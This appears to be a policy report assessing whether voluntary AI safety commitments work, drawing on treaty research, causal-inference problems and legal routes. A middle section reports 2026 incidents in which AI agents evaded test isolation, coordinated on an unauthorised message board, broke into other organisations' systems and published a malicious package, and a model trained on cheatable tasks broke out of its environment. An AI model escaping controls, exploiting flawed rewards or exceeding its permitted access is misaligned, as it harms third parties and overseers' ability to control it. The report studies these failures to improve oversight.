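Evidence from many treaties depends less on the details of any single programme. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the quantitative research on whether treaties work. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, his team went through 24,096 records, found 224 relevant studies, and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

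Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable effect overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. In those five fields, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, gives financial sanctions and expulsion as examples of enforcement. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency requirements showed no such association, which counts against the managerial school's reliance on transparency.

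The finding on enforcement is weaker than evidence from an experiment, because governments choose which treaties get penalties. They may attach penalties to promises they already intend to keep, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is, or to promises that are unusually hard to keep, which would make it look less useful.

The average is also hard to interpret because the team put very different outcomes on one scale by converting each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A treaty that cut some harm by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5%, gets a score of 4. One that cut it by 20%, with a standard error of 10%, gets a score of 2. The first effect is more certain, but the second is probably much more valuable. A low average can therefore mean that treaties had little effect or that researchers measured their effects imprecisely. Poirier and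 Hoffman say that many treaties may simply lack rigorous study.

Selection could also affect some of the results. The studies found larger effects when they measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may influence governments. The history of Article VIII suggests another possible explanation, that governments sign when they are already changing course.

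Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. The reviewed studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman think repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic rewards, expecting few consequences if they broke it.

### When nearly every leading developer has signed

All the methods above need a comparison, and few are available in AI. Nearly every leading American developer signed the 2023 White House commitments, and the companies that didn't sign differ from those that did in size, country or business. Results from a tiny comparison group would also be easy to misread. If one of ten similar developers declined to sign, it would have the worst safety record one time in ten by chance alone.

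The order in which companies signed may not separate the effect of a commitment from the choice to join. Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories to the White House commitments tended to score higher, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum. The two groups overlap almost entirely, because all six Forum members were among the seven companies that signed in July 2023. Based on the published scores, the six Forum members averaged at least 73% and the other ten companies at most 41%.

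That gap doesn't show that signing early, or signing at all, improved any company's conduct. The July text named leading models of the time, and their developers were among the first to sign. The promise on model weights was a poor fit for some later signatories, which mostly didn't develop models. The early group also included some of the world's largest technology companies, which had more staff to run safety programmes and publish reports on them. The second group signed only two months after the first, too short a lead to explain a gap of more than 30 points by the end of 2024.

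Some of the credited practices may be older than the commitments. Wang and colleagues' AI search covered everything since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signing. To use the scores as causal evidence, an assessor would have to date each practice and score every company at signing and again later. If, for example, the early group had gone from 62% to 73% and the later group from 31% to 41%, the gains would be 11 and 10 points, and almost the whole gap between the groups would have existed at signing.

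Within one company, an assessor can compare practices that the company promised with similar ones that it didn't. Suppose that in the two years after signing, a company expands testing by outsiders, which it promised, from 40% of releases to 80%, and monitoring of its models after release, which it didn't promise, from 30% to 60%. The promised practice grew by ten percentage points more. Because both practices belong to the same company, its wealth and culture can't explain this gap as easily as they could explain a gap between companies.

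The comparison still fails if the company promised outside testing because it already planned to expand that testing. Practices that negotiators dropped from a late draft for unrelated reasons would make a better comparison than ones that nobody proposed. The assessor should also check whether the company took staff away from monitoring to do the testing. If it did, part of the ten-point difference would come from neglecting monitoring, and the comparison would exaggerate the benefit.

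The July 2023 commitments allow another comparison of this kind, because they covered only models that beat the industry's best at the time. If a company tested a model just above that threshold much more thoroughly than one just below it, the commitment is a plausible cause. Comparing its most powerful model with its smallest would be much less informative, since developers have other reasons to test powerful models more.

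When a company begins a practice shortly after signing, the timing alone is weak evidence that the commitment caused it, because other events may have prompted it. In October 2023, three months after the first companies signed, the White House issued an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. The order's withdrawal in January 2025 helps a little in separating the two effects, because the voluntary commitments stayed in place. If a company stopped a practice soon afterwards, the order had probably been supporting it. If the practice continued, the commitment is only one possible reason.

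The record should begin before negotiations, since companies that expect to sign may act early. An assessor must then decide whether a company made early changes to prepare for the pledge or found it easy to sign because it had already made them. Dates alone aren't enough to decide this, as the argument over Article VIII showed.

Internal records can sometimes show whether a commitment changed a company's behavior. Suppose a security team asks for money to monitor access to model weights, and managers refuse twice. After the company signs the commitment, they approve the same request and give the commitment as their reason. That would be good evidence of an effect, provided that no theft, new law or customer demand came in between. If managers had already approved the budget before the negotiations, that would be good evidence against an effect. A memo that merely mentions the commitment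 is weaker evidence, because staff may cite the commitment to win support for something that managers would have approved anyway.

Future commitments could allow a comparison even if every company signs, by randomizing the order in which companies adopt the promised practices. Suppose ten companies promise to introduce outside testing and stricter control of model weights within a year. A lottery could decide which five must introduce testing in the first six months and which five must tighten weight security, with each group's remaining practice due at the end of the year. At six months, each group would serve as the comparison for the other.

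This would measure whether a deadline in a commitment brings a practice forward, which is a narrower question than what companies would do with no commitment. With only ten companies, it would detect only large effects. For example, if four of the five companies with the early testing deadline had started outside testing, compared with two of the other five, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 26% of the time.

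## Checking whether the promised practices lower risk

A commitment that leads a company to adopt a practice lowers risk only if the practice works. The fifth check is whether it does. The AI incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 are a good reason not to assume so, because several of the most serious happened during cybersecurity tests, a form of the adversarial testing that AI companies have promised since 2023.

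Companies often run these tests with reduced safeguards to measure everything a model can do. In July, OpenAI was testing agents that it meant to keep offline and separate from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around those controls, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

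Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models could reach the internet because of a configuration mistake in tests that an outside partner had built. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

A scorer would count tests like these towards adherence. The tests may still have reduced risk overall, because testing can reveal dangers before a model reaches the public, but an assessor has to subtract the harm the tests caused.

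### When a kept promise misses its goal

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this kind of problem a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation does what its policy requires but the policy does not achieve its purpose. They think this has become more common and more consequential than the older problem of organisations ignoring their own policies. Organisations that closely monitor activities with an unclear link to their goals tend to become more complicated, keep reforming themselves and divert resources from their core work.

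Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that getting companies to truly comply with a standard, rather than just appear to, can widen the gap between what they do and what the standard is meant to achieve. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade's, which operate in what he calls opaque fields, where outsiders struggle to see what companies do, trace its effects or measure the results. Because companies can easily pretend to comply there, the standards' designers get more of them to comply by writing precise rules that apply to everybody, attaching strong incentives and teaching one set of best practices.

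The same strictness can make the standard worse at achieving its goal. Problems such as poverty have many connected causes, so a rule that addresses one cause may worsen another. Because local conditions vary, a rule that helps in one place may do harm elsewhere. Strict rules can also prevent a company from using a better method that the designers didn't think of.

Wijen gives the example of Fairtrade's ban on child labour. Critics of Fairtrade reported that many small farmers said enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income and with it the children's chances of going to school. A farm could comply perfectly and still leave those children worse off. Wijen suggests that in very poor regions, limiting children's hours and tasks and requiring employers to provide schooling might work better than a ban.

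Wijen's paper is conceptual and has no new data, and the Fairtrade examples come from the scheme's critics. It gives good reasons why strict rules might backfire but can't show how often they do. Wijen also limits the argument to opaque fields. He considers athletics fairly transparent, so strict doping tests there need not undermine fair play.

Some parts of AI safety are easy to check, and others are hard. Checking whether a test environment can reach the internet is fairly easy, and Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A strict rule requiring that check before every test would probably have improved both compliance and safety.

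It is hard to know which tests will reveal a model's dangerous tendencies. Anthropic, for example, had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. If an industry rule had required 50 standard tests, none of them like this exercise, a company could have run them all and still missed the danger. Its staff would also have had less time to devise other tests.

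Wijen recommends checking rules for side effects, encouraging members to adopt the standard's goals as their own, and combining a few universal rules with others tailored to particular settings. An AI commitment could follow the last suggestion by fixing the rules for isolation and letting testers choose which dangers to look for. An independent reviewer would then have to judge how well the testers had looked.

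### A causal chain for one promise

An assessor can look for a means–ends gap by listing every step between the promised practice and a lower risk. A promise to test models before release involves five steps. The 2026 incidents include a failure at each step, although the failures come from different companies and mostly happened during testing, not after release.

| Link | Evidence that it holds | A failure in 2026 |
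|---|---|---|
| Testing finds a danger | Testers find flaws that somebody else planted, and few serious flaws turn up later | Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe |
| The finding reaches someone with authority | Dated reports and alerts, with replies from people who can stop the work | An OpenAI team saw unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know its significance |
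| The company adds a safeguard | Records of which systems the safeguard covers and when it was running | OpenAI did not extend its production safeguards to the tests involved |
| The safeguard works | Results with and without it, including attacks that its designers had not seen | One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |
| Harm becomes less likely | Fewer serious incidents for the same amount of use, with no sign that the danger has moved elsewhere | The tests themselves led to break-ins at other organisations |

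Rough estimates of how often each step succeeds can show which step most limits the benefit. Suppose testing finds 90% of dangers, 80% of those findings reach someone with authority, 90% of those lead to a safeguard, and the safeguard works half the time. The practice then stops 32% of dangers (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50). Perfect testing would raise this only to 36%, while a perfect safeguard would raise it to 65%. If a quarter of the harm stopped this way then happens by another route, such as when attackers switch to a different model, the practice removes 24% of the risk rather than 32%.

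That 24% is the share of risk that the full practice removes, which is the last factor in the formula for risk reduction. The figures here are invented, and real ones would be uncertain. Even so, the exercise can show that a promise covers only the first link, as when a company promises only to test and can keep its promise without fixing anything it finds.

### Why counting disasters cannot settle the matter

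The number of catastrophes would be the most direct evidence of whether the promised practices lower risk, but catastrophes are too rare for a count to be useful. Suppose six companies keep a promise for three years, or 18 company-years, without causing a catastrophe. If each company-year independently has a chance *p* of a catastrophe, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)¹⁸.

The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. A handy approximation, known as the rule of three, is to divide three by the number of observations:

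**upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ 18 = about one in six per company-year**

The exact upper bound is 15.3% per company per year. At that rate, six companies would together cause nearly one catastrophe a year. The record is also consistent with a risk close to zero. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would require 300 company-years without a catastrophe, or 50 years for six companies.

The same record is weak evidence of whether the promise helped. If the promise cut the risk from 2% to 1% per company-year, the chance of 18 clean company-years would rise from 70% to 83%, so observing them would multiply the odds that the promise had worked by only 1.2.

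The record is weaker evidence than even these figures suggest. Company-years are not independent if companies use similar methods or the same suppliers. One partner built all the tests in Anthropic's four incidents, so a single supplier's mistake can affect many tests. The risk also changes as models improve, so a safe year with a 2023 model is weak evidence about a 2026 model.

### Near misses

Near misses, in which a danger gets past some protections but does limited damage, happen more often than disasters and can reveal weaknesses earlier. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". But the number of near misses a company reports depends heavily on how hard it looks for them.

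A company that had not searched its transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a test, would have reported none of the four incidents that Anthropic found. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, it found the fourth among transcripts of tests with internet access that its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

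The incident rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. The first three incidents involved six test runs, or one for every 23,500 transcripts in the first search. All four incidents together involved seven runs, or one for every 69 million transcripts in the largest search. The second rate is far lower, but about 98% of the transcripts behind it showed no sign of internet access in the initial scan. An assessor who wants to know how models behave when they can reach outside systems should leave most of those transcripts out.

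Reported near misses can also fall because people have stopped reporting them. METR acknowledges that while drafting its Hugging Face report, it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. A government that counts every report against the company will give others the same reason to keep quiet.

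### Tests of the safeguards

Developers can test safeguards without waiting for an accident. After its incidents, Anthropic tested whether its monitors and filters would have caught them. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. The cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three incidents that the company studied in depth, and the filters for autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of them.

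OpenAI reports that the standard ChatGPT setup can reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during these tests by a factor of more than 100. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

Those results are encouraging, but each company was testing its own safeguards against incidents it had already studied. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one. It would be better for an outside team to design its own attacks and keep them secret until the test. The company could still influence the result by giving the team too little time, providing a better-protected version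 than customers use, or publishing only favourable results.

Anthropic credits government testers in the United States and Britain with materially improving the security of its systems. To judge the size of the improvement, an assessor would want the testers' results from before and after the company's fixes. Outside testing also has risks. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

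A safeguard can also pass every test but not run everywhere it is needed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. If a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it screens but screens only 80% of traffic, it stops about 79% of dangerous requests overall, and fewer if they are concentrated in unscreened traffic. Testers should therefore check a safeguard's coverage as well as its performance.

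The most useful published evidence about a particular practice may come from an Anthropic experiment on training. Anthropic tries to find and repair training tasks that reward a model for cheating. To see what happens without that work, its researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks with this flaw. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model behaved better before the extra training, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

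The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that removing flawed tasks can reduce dangerous behaviour. It doesn't show how much Anthropic's normal repairs achieve, because the experiment used a much higher share of flawed tasks than ordinary training would. In its spring review, Anthropic flagged just over 10% of its training tasks for problems of all kinds. Two other limitations are that Anthropic ran the experiment itself and that a model may behave differently in a simulation.

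### Time to detect and contain an incident

If a company cannot prevent every incident, it can limit the damage by noticing quickly and stopping the activity. But detection time depends on which event it is measured from. At OpenAI, a security alert on 19 July triggered the investigation that uncovered the Hugging Face attack. The alert came eight days after agents first broke into Hugging Face, 54 days after an agent first got unintended internet access, and 68 days after agents left their first message for one another.

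OpenAI could also argue that it detected the problem in late May, when one of its teams saw some of this activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. An assessor should therefore measure time to detection and time to containment separately, and set the starting point for both in advance.

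Average detection time can also mislead, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic later found one from January, about seven months after it happened. Finding it was an improvement, but it raised the company's average detection time. A company can therefore keep its average down by not searching old records.

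Drills avoid some of these problems. An outside team could stage harmless incidents on random dates and time how long the company takes to stop them. OpenAI now expects staff responding to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A drill could test whether they do. Companies might still meet the target by dismissing too many alarms, so the outside team should also recheck a random sample of dismissed alarms. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

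### Why companies with high scores reported incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest adherence scores on the White House commitments at the end of 2024. Both reported serious incidents in 2026. These incidents don't show that adherence made the companies less safe, because there are at least four other explanations for why they happened and why people know about them.

The best-supported claim is that the companies' practices were weak, because companies have little reason to invent such failings. Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer of defence where it needed several, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. OpenAI had monitors that could have flagged the activity but did not run them on the tests involved.

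Greater model capability probably contributed too, because an older model with the same accidental internet connection might not have been able to do much with it. But capability does not fully determine a model's behaviour. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The company warns that its simulations may not predict real-world behaviour.

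Better detection and more disclosure help explain the timing. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and the incidents it found went back to January. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden rise in the summer, but much of the change was in how hard companies were looking. A company with no reported incidents may have had none, or it may not have searched or published what it found. OpenAI was not entirely free to keep quiet, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

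To tell these explanations apart, an assessor would date incidents by when they happened, divide the number of incidents by the number of comparable tests, and have the same outside team search every company's records. Running old and new models in the same test environment would help show how much the models had changed. No such comparison across companies is available yet, so the incidents are strong evidence that particular safeguards failed but weak evidence about whether companies with high adherence scores are more dangerous than others.

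Outside investigations have not filled this gap. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, and its planned fixes were outside the investigation's scope. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should assess whether planned fixes would reliably address the root causes. Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR wider access to transcripts and staff to investigate Anthropic's incidents.

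### Lower risk and low risk

A practice can lower risk and still leave it high. In Anthropic's simulation, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 80% to 30%, which is a large improvement but still a high rate. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction could also leave a high risk. If half of all agents would otherwise attack infrastructure (a hypothetical rate), one in 200 still would after the reduction, or about 100 out of 20,000 agents.

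Total risk can also rise while a commitment is helping. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Benchmark scores do not measure risk, but suppose the risk of a catastrophe starts at 1% a year and doubles with each year's worth of progress at the old pace. After a year at the new pace, the risk would be about 3.7% a year, and a commitment that halved it would still leave it at about 1.9%, higher than at the start.

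| | After one year at the old pace | After one year at 1.9 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the promised practice | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Risk with a practice that halves it | 1.0% | 1.9% |

At the old pace, the practice exactly offsets the risk added by a year of progress. At the faster pace, it removes more risk in absolute terms, but people still face almost twice the risk they faced a year earlier. A government needs to compare the two rows to judge whether the commitment was worthwhile, but it needs to decide whether a 1.9% risk is acceptable before allowing a more capable model.

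The Next Web reports that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. The risk might have been higher without the company's safeguards, so the new rating does not mean that they had no effect.

A safety case is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company states a claim, for example that a model has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. It then breaks the claim into smaller ones, such as that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that monitors would stop it from using that ability, and gives evidence for each. Because the argument is written down, critics can challenge a particular step instead of a general assurance.

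The calculation can be badly wrong if safeguards miss the same attacks. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks and their failures are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both, but if they miss exactly the same attacks, one in 100 does. A safety case can also leave out a route to harm, as Anthropic's pre-release tests did.

In an adequacy review, an outsider judges whether such an argument holds up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July. But METR also thinks the models may plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold by then. These findings are compatible, because a warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it while the risk is still low. A compliance reviewer might fault Anthropic for missing the threshold even though METR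 found the risk low.

The amount of evidence behind such reviews varies widely. For the review on automated research, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive non-public data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this second review but made no redactions.

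Readers do not always see more evidence when reviewers get more access. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public largely dependent on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team could review the same evidence without seeing METR's conclusions, to show how much the verdict depends on the reviewer.

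## When easy commitments help and when they do harm

If the five checks show that nearly every signatory kept a promise that required little, a government still has to decide whether to welcome the promise, press for a harder one or pass a law. Some easy commitments have become strict over time, while others have taken the place of stricter rules.

### What a modest promise can start

A promise that is easy for most signatories may be hard for a few. Suppose five companies test 90%, 80%, 60%, 20% and 10% of their releases, and all of them promise to test at least half. Three already do, but if the other two raise their testing to 50%, the average rises from 52% to 66%. If those two also cause most of the risk, a low minimum that they accept could do more good than a demanding one that only the other three would sign.

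A modest agreement can also produce the measurements and definitions that a stricter one needs. European countries spent nearly two decades building networks to monitor air pollution and models of where it travels, partly with money from a special 1984 protocol. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, explains that this work made the 1994 sulphur agreement possible. That agreement replaced the uniform 30% cut set in 1985 with a focus on the sources most responsible for pollution above what ecosystems could tolerate. Victor also warns that hardly anyone checks or uses the data that most environmental agreements collect, so requiring countries to report is not enough.

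The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework may have had a similar benefit. It required little more than a document, but outsiders could then compare the documents line by line. Stelling and colleagues found that a company outside the five leading developers had the best provision on 16 of their 65 criteria, which suggests that even the leaders could improve by copying others. Lawmakers could also attach legal duties to a kind of document that already existed.

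### How the Montreal Protocol became strict

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known example of a treaty that started modestly and became strict. The 1987 text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s, and scholars dispute how demanding even that was. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end the use of these CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. In 2016 the Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons. Industry had adopted these because they don't deplete the ozone layer, but they strongly warm the climate.

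According to Victor, three things allowed the earlier tightening. First, new substitutes made it cheaper to give up the old chemicals. Second, a coalition led by India refused to strengthen the protocol in 1990 unless richer countries set up a fund to compensate poorer members. The fund went on to distribute nearly $1 billion. Third, the protocol threatened trade sanctions against countries that stayed out. The compensation and the threat of sanctions led nearly every country to join, including North Korea.

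Enforcement did not tighten to the same extent. Governments designed the procedure for handling breaches after they had agreed to most of the commitments, and some would accept only a weak procedure because they feared a strong one. By late 1994 it was clear that Russia, Belarus and Ukraine would miss the 1996 deadline, and diplomatic pressure had failed to get even data from Russia. Russia supplied the data, and eventually a plan, after an international fund offered to pay part of its costs if it went through the procedure. Western governments had also informally threatened sanctions.

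An AI commitment could have its own versions of these conditions. Better tools could make it cheaper to protect model weights, governments could buy only from signatories, and a fund could help small developers pay for outside testing. Without these conditions, a timetable for tightening the commitment may achieve little. The Paris Agreement has such a timetable, but Kustova, Dietz and colleagues (2025) report in *The Paris Agreement Turns 10* that only 25 of the agreement's 195 parties had submitted their pledges for 2035 by mid-2025. The agreement relies on open reporting to build trust, and on trust to raise ambition. Kustova and colleagues find that most of the reporting system has been built, but ambition still falls short.

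### Bold goals that signatories miss

Some researchers would set a bold goal and accept that signatories will often miss it. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) collects case studies of how governments carried out their promises. In its conclusions, Raustiala and Victor point to many instances in which "non-binding agreements have had greater influence on behavior" than binding ones.

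A likely reason is that a government facing legal consequences will promise only what it is sure it can deliver. *Compliance with International Environmental Treaties* (1997), a commentary that draws on the same research, describes how non-binding instruments on North Sea pollution and nitrogen oxides let the most eager governments adopt stricter goals. Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, also found that negotiators agree on ambitious goals more easily in non-binding texts. They attribute this mainly to the flexibility of such texts, and to a lesser extent to governments avoiding domestic ratification or worrying less about compliance costs.

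This evidence has the selection problem that affects other voluntary programmes, because governments that set bold goals may have been planning large changes anyway. A non-binding goal can also get credit for cuts that a binding law on the same pollution produced. Later studies conflict on whether binding or non-binding agreements work better.

Even so, bold goals may work, which is a good reason not to reward adherence alone. Suppose a company expects to test between 40% and 80% of its releases next year, with every figure in that range equally likely. If it promises 40%, it is certain to keep its promise. If it promises 60%, it has a 50% chance, and at 70% the chance falls to 25%. A government that gives contracts only to companies that kept their promises encourages this one to promise 40%. The public then loses any extra testing that a higher goal would have prompted. The government would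 do better to reward the level of testing the company reached and ask it to explain any gap between that level and its goal.

### How easy promises can do harm

An easy promise can make a problem look solved. Victor argues that politicians under pressure over an expensive problem have good reason to sign a treaty that looks important and requires little. The United States led the 1972 convention against dumping radioactive waste at sea after passing a law to stop its own dumping. A country can comply with the Ramsar Convention on wetlands by listing one site and making minimal efforts to protect it. A citizen who hears that compliance is nearly perfect could easily conclude that wetlands are safe.

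That kind of reassurance can reduce demand for regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials in the United States. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The experiments measured what people wanted after learning about a programme, so they don't show how often such programmes have stopped a law from passing.

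But delay is not always bad for the public. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to pay to organise and lobby for stricter rules. Companies can sometimes prevent this lobbying by cutting just enough pollution.

An invented example shows how both the public and companies can gain from voluntary testing. Suppose the public could get a law by lobbying that requires companies to test 60% of their releases. Each percentage point is worth one unit to the public and lobbying costs 25 units, so the public would gain 35 units after lobbying costs. If companies voluntarily test 44%, a new law would raise the figure to 64%, but lobbying would leave the public with 39 units (64 − 25), so the public does better to accept the voluntary 44%. The companies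 also gain, because they test less than the first law would have required and save their own lobbying costs.

In this example the public gains even though companies test 44% of releases instead of 60%, because it avoids the cost of a political fight. An assessor who cares only about risk would prefer the law. According to an earlier version of the paper, from 1998, self-regulation can leave pollution even further from the best level for society. The model also leaves out people who would be harmed but don't lobby, such as those in other countries.

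The model also assumes that consumers can see what companies have done and that companies cannot undo it, for example because they have built the cuts into their production technology. Both assumptions fit AI badly, because outsiders can observe few of an AI company's practices and the company can rewrite its safety framework. If the public believes that companies test 44% of releases when they test only 10%, it will not lobby, and will end up with 10 units instead of 35 or more.

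Companies also make an effort only if the threat of regulation is credible. If organising is too hard for the public, there is no law for companies to head off. If it is very easy, companies may do nothing voluntarily, because heading off a law would take more than they can offer. The 1998 version includes some supporting evidence. American releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and releases were lower in states where a statistical model predicted a larger share of people in conservation groups. The list of chemicals appears to match that of the 33/50 programme, so existing law may explain part of the fall.

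Easy promises can also let careless companies benefit from careful ones' reputations. If every signatory uses the same label, customers cannot tell which ones did the work. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had this problem when members' plants polluted more than comparable plants outside it. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that one member, Union Carbide, used the programme as a reason to refuse stricter practices. Organisers who want every company to join often have to settle for what the least careful one will accept. Labels with the weakest requirements may therefore discourage regulation the most. Publishing each company's results and expelling companies that fall short would make free riding harder.

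### How a voluntary promise can gain legal force

Three legal routes can give a voluntary promise some force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a large developer's own published framework. Stelling and colleagues wrote in about March 2026 that it was still unclear what would count as a violation. Under the law, a large developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

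A fine of that size may deter very little by itself. The hypothetical company that lost $50 million for each week it delayed a model would earn back $1 million in under four hours. Repeated violations would cost more, and an official finding could damage the company's reputation or help people who sue it.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Signing the accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but they must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Developers that refuse must still meet the Act's requirements. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission could fine these developers from August 2026.

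Consumer-protection law is the least certain of the three. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. In a commentary on the White House accord, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes the argument that the FTC could punish companies for breaking public promises. But the accord doesn't specify which sanctions the government could use, or whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. The FTC would probably find it easier to challenge a false statement of fact, such as a claim that outsiders had tested a model, than a vague promise to manage risks responsibly. The argument also wouldn't apply to a new developer that had made no promises.

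### Do enforceable promises become weaker?

If the law punishes a company only for breaking its own promises, it is safest to promise less. A company that promises ten tests and runs nine could be punished, even though it runs more tests than a company that promises two and runs both. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) describes a related danger. Self-regulation may prevent a law, but if the law passes anyway, regulators may demand more from the companies that have shown they can do more.

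Enforcement can also lead to more ambitious commitments. Carnegie Council notes that states may accept them when a binding agreement gives them confidence that others will do the same. SB 53's fines for breaking a framework give companies little of this confidence, because each company is held only to its own framework and a rival's may be much weaker.

Two companies made their frameworks weaker or less specific, as we would expect if they feared liability. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some situations. In August, it dropped the testing commitment and said only that it "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind's framework had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. The September 2025 version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives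 no number. It also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

Both revisions came after the EU published its code and while SB 53 was before California's legislature or governor. The timing fits with companies removing wording that could expose them to penalties, but competition or a change of mind about what was practical could also explain the edits. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either set of changes. The Future of Life Institute observed that frameworks grew fuller as legal deadlines approached, which is compatible with these edits because a company can cover more subjects while committing less firmly on each.

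Legal force probably encourages cautious wording, though two frameworks are weak evidence of how much. A law can limit the problem by setting minimum content as well as penalising breaches, as the EU code does for its signatories. An assessor can compare versions of a framework from before and after a law and count how often "will" became "may".

### First step or resting place

An assessor usually can't tell at signing whether an easy commitment will lead to a harder one. The signs in the table appear over the next few years.

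| What to check | Signs of a first step | Signs of a resting place |
|---|---|---|
| Practice compared with the text | Signatories exceed the requirement, and the next version demands more | Signatories exceed the requirement for years, and nobody raises it |
| Revision dates | The text sets dates, and signatories tighten it on time | The text sets no dates, or signatories let them pass |
| Wording | Numbers and firm duties replace general aims | Companies add exceptions and discretion |
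| Reports | Outsiders check the data and use it to set the next requirement | Companies file reports that nobody uses |
| Companies outside | They lose contracts or access, and small ones can get help to join | They lose nothing by staying out |
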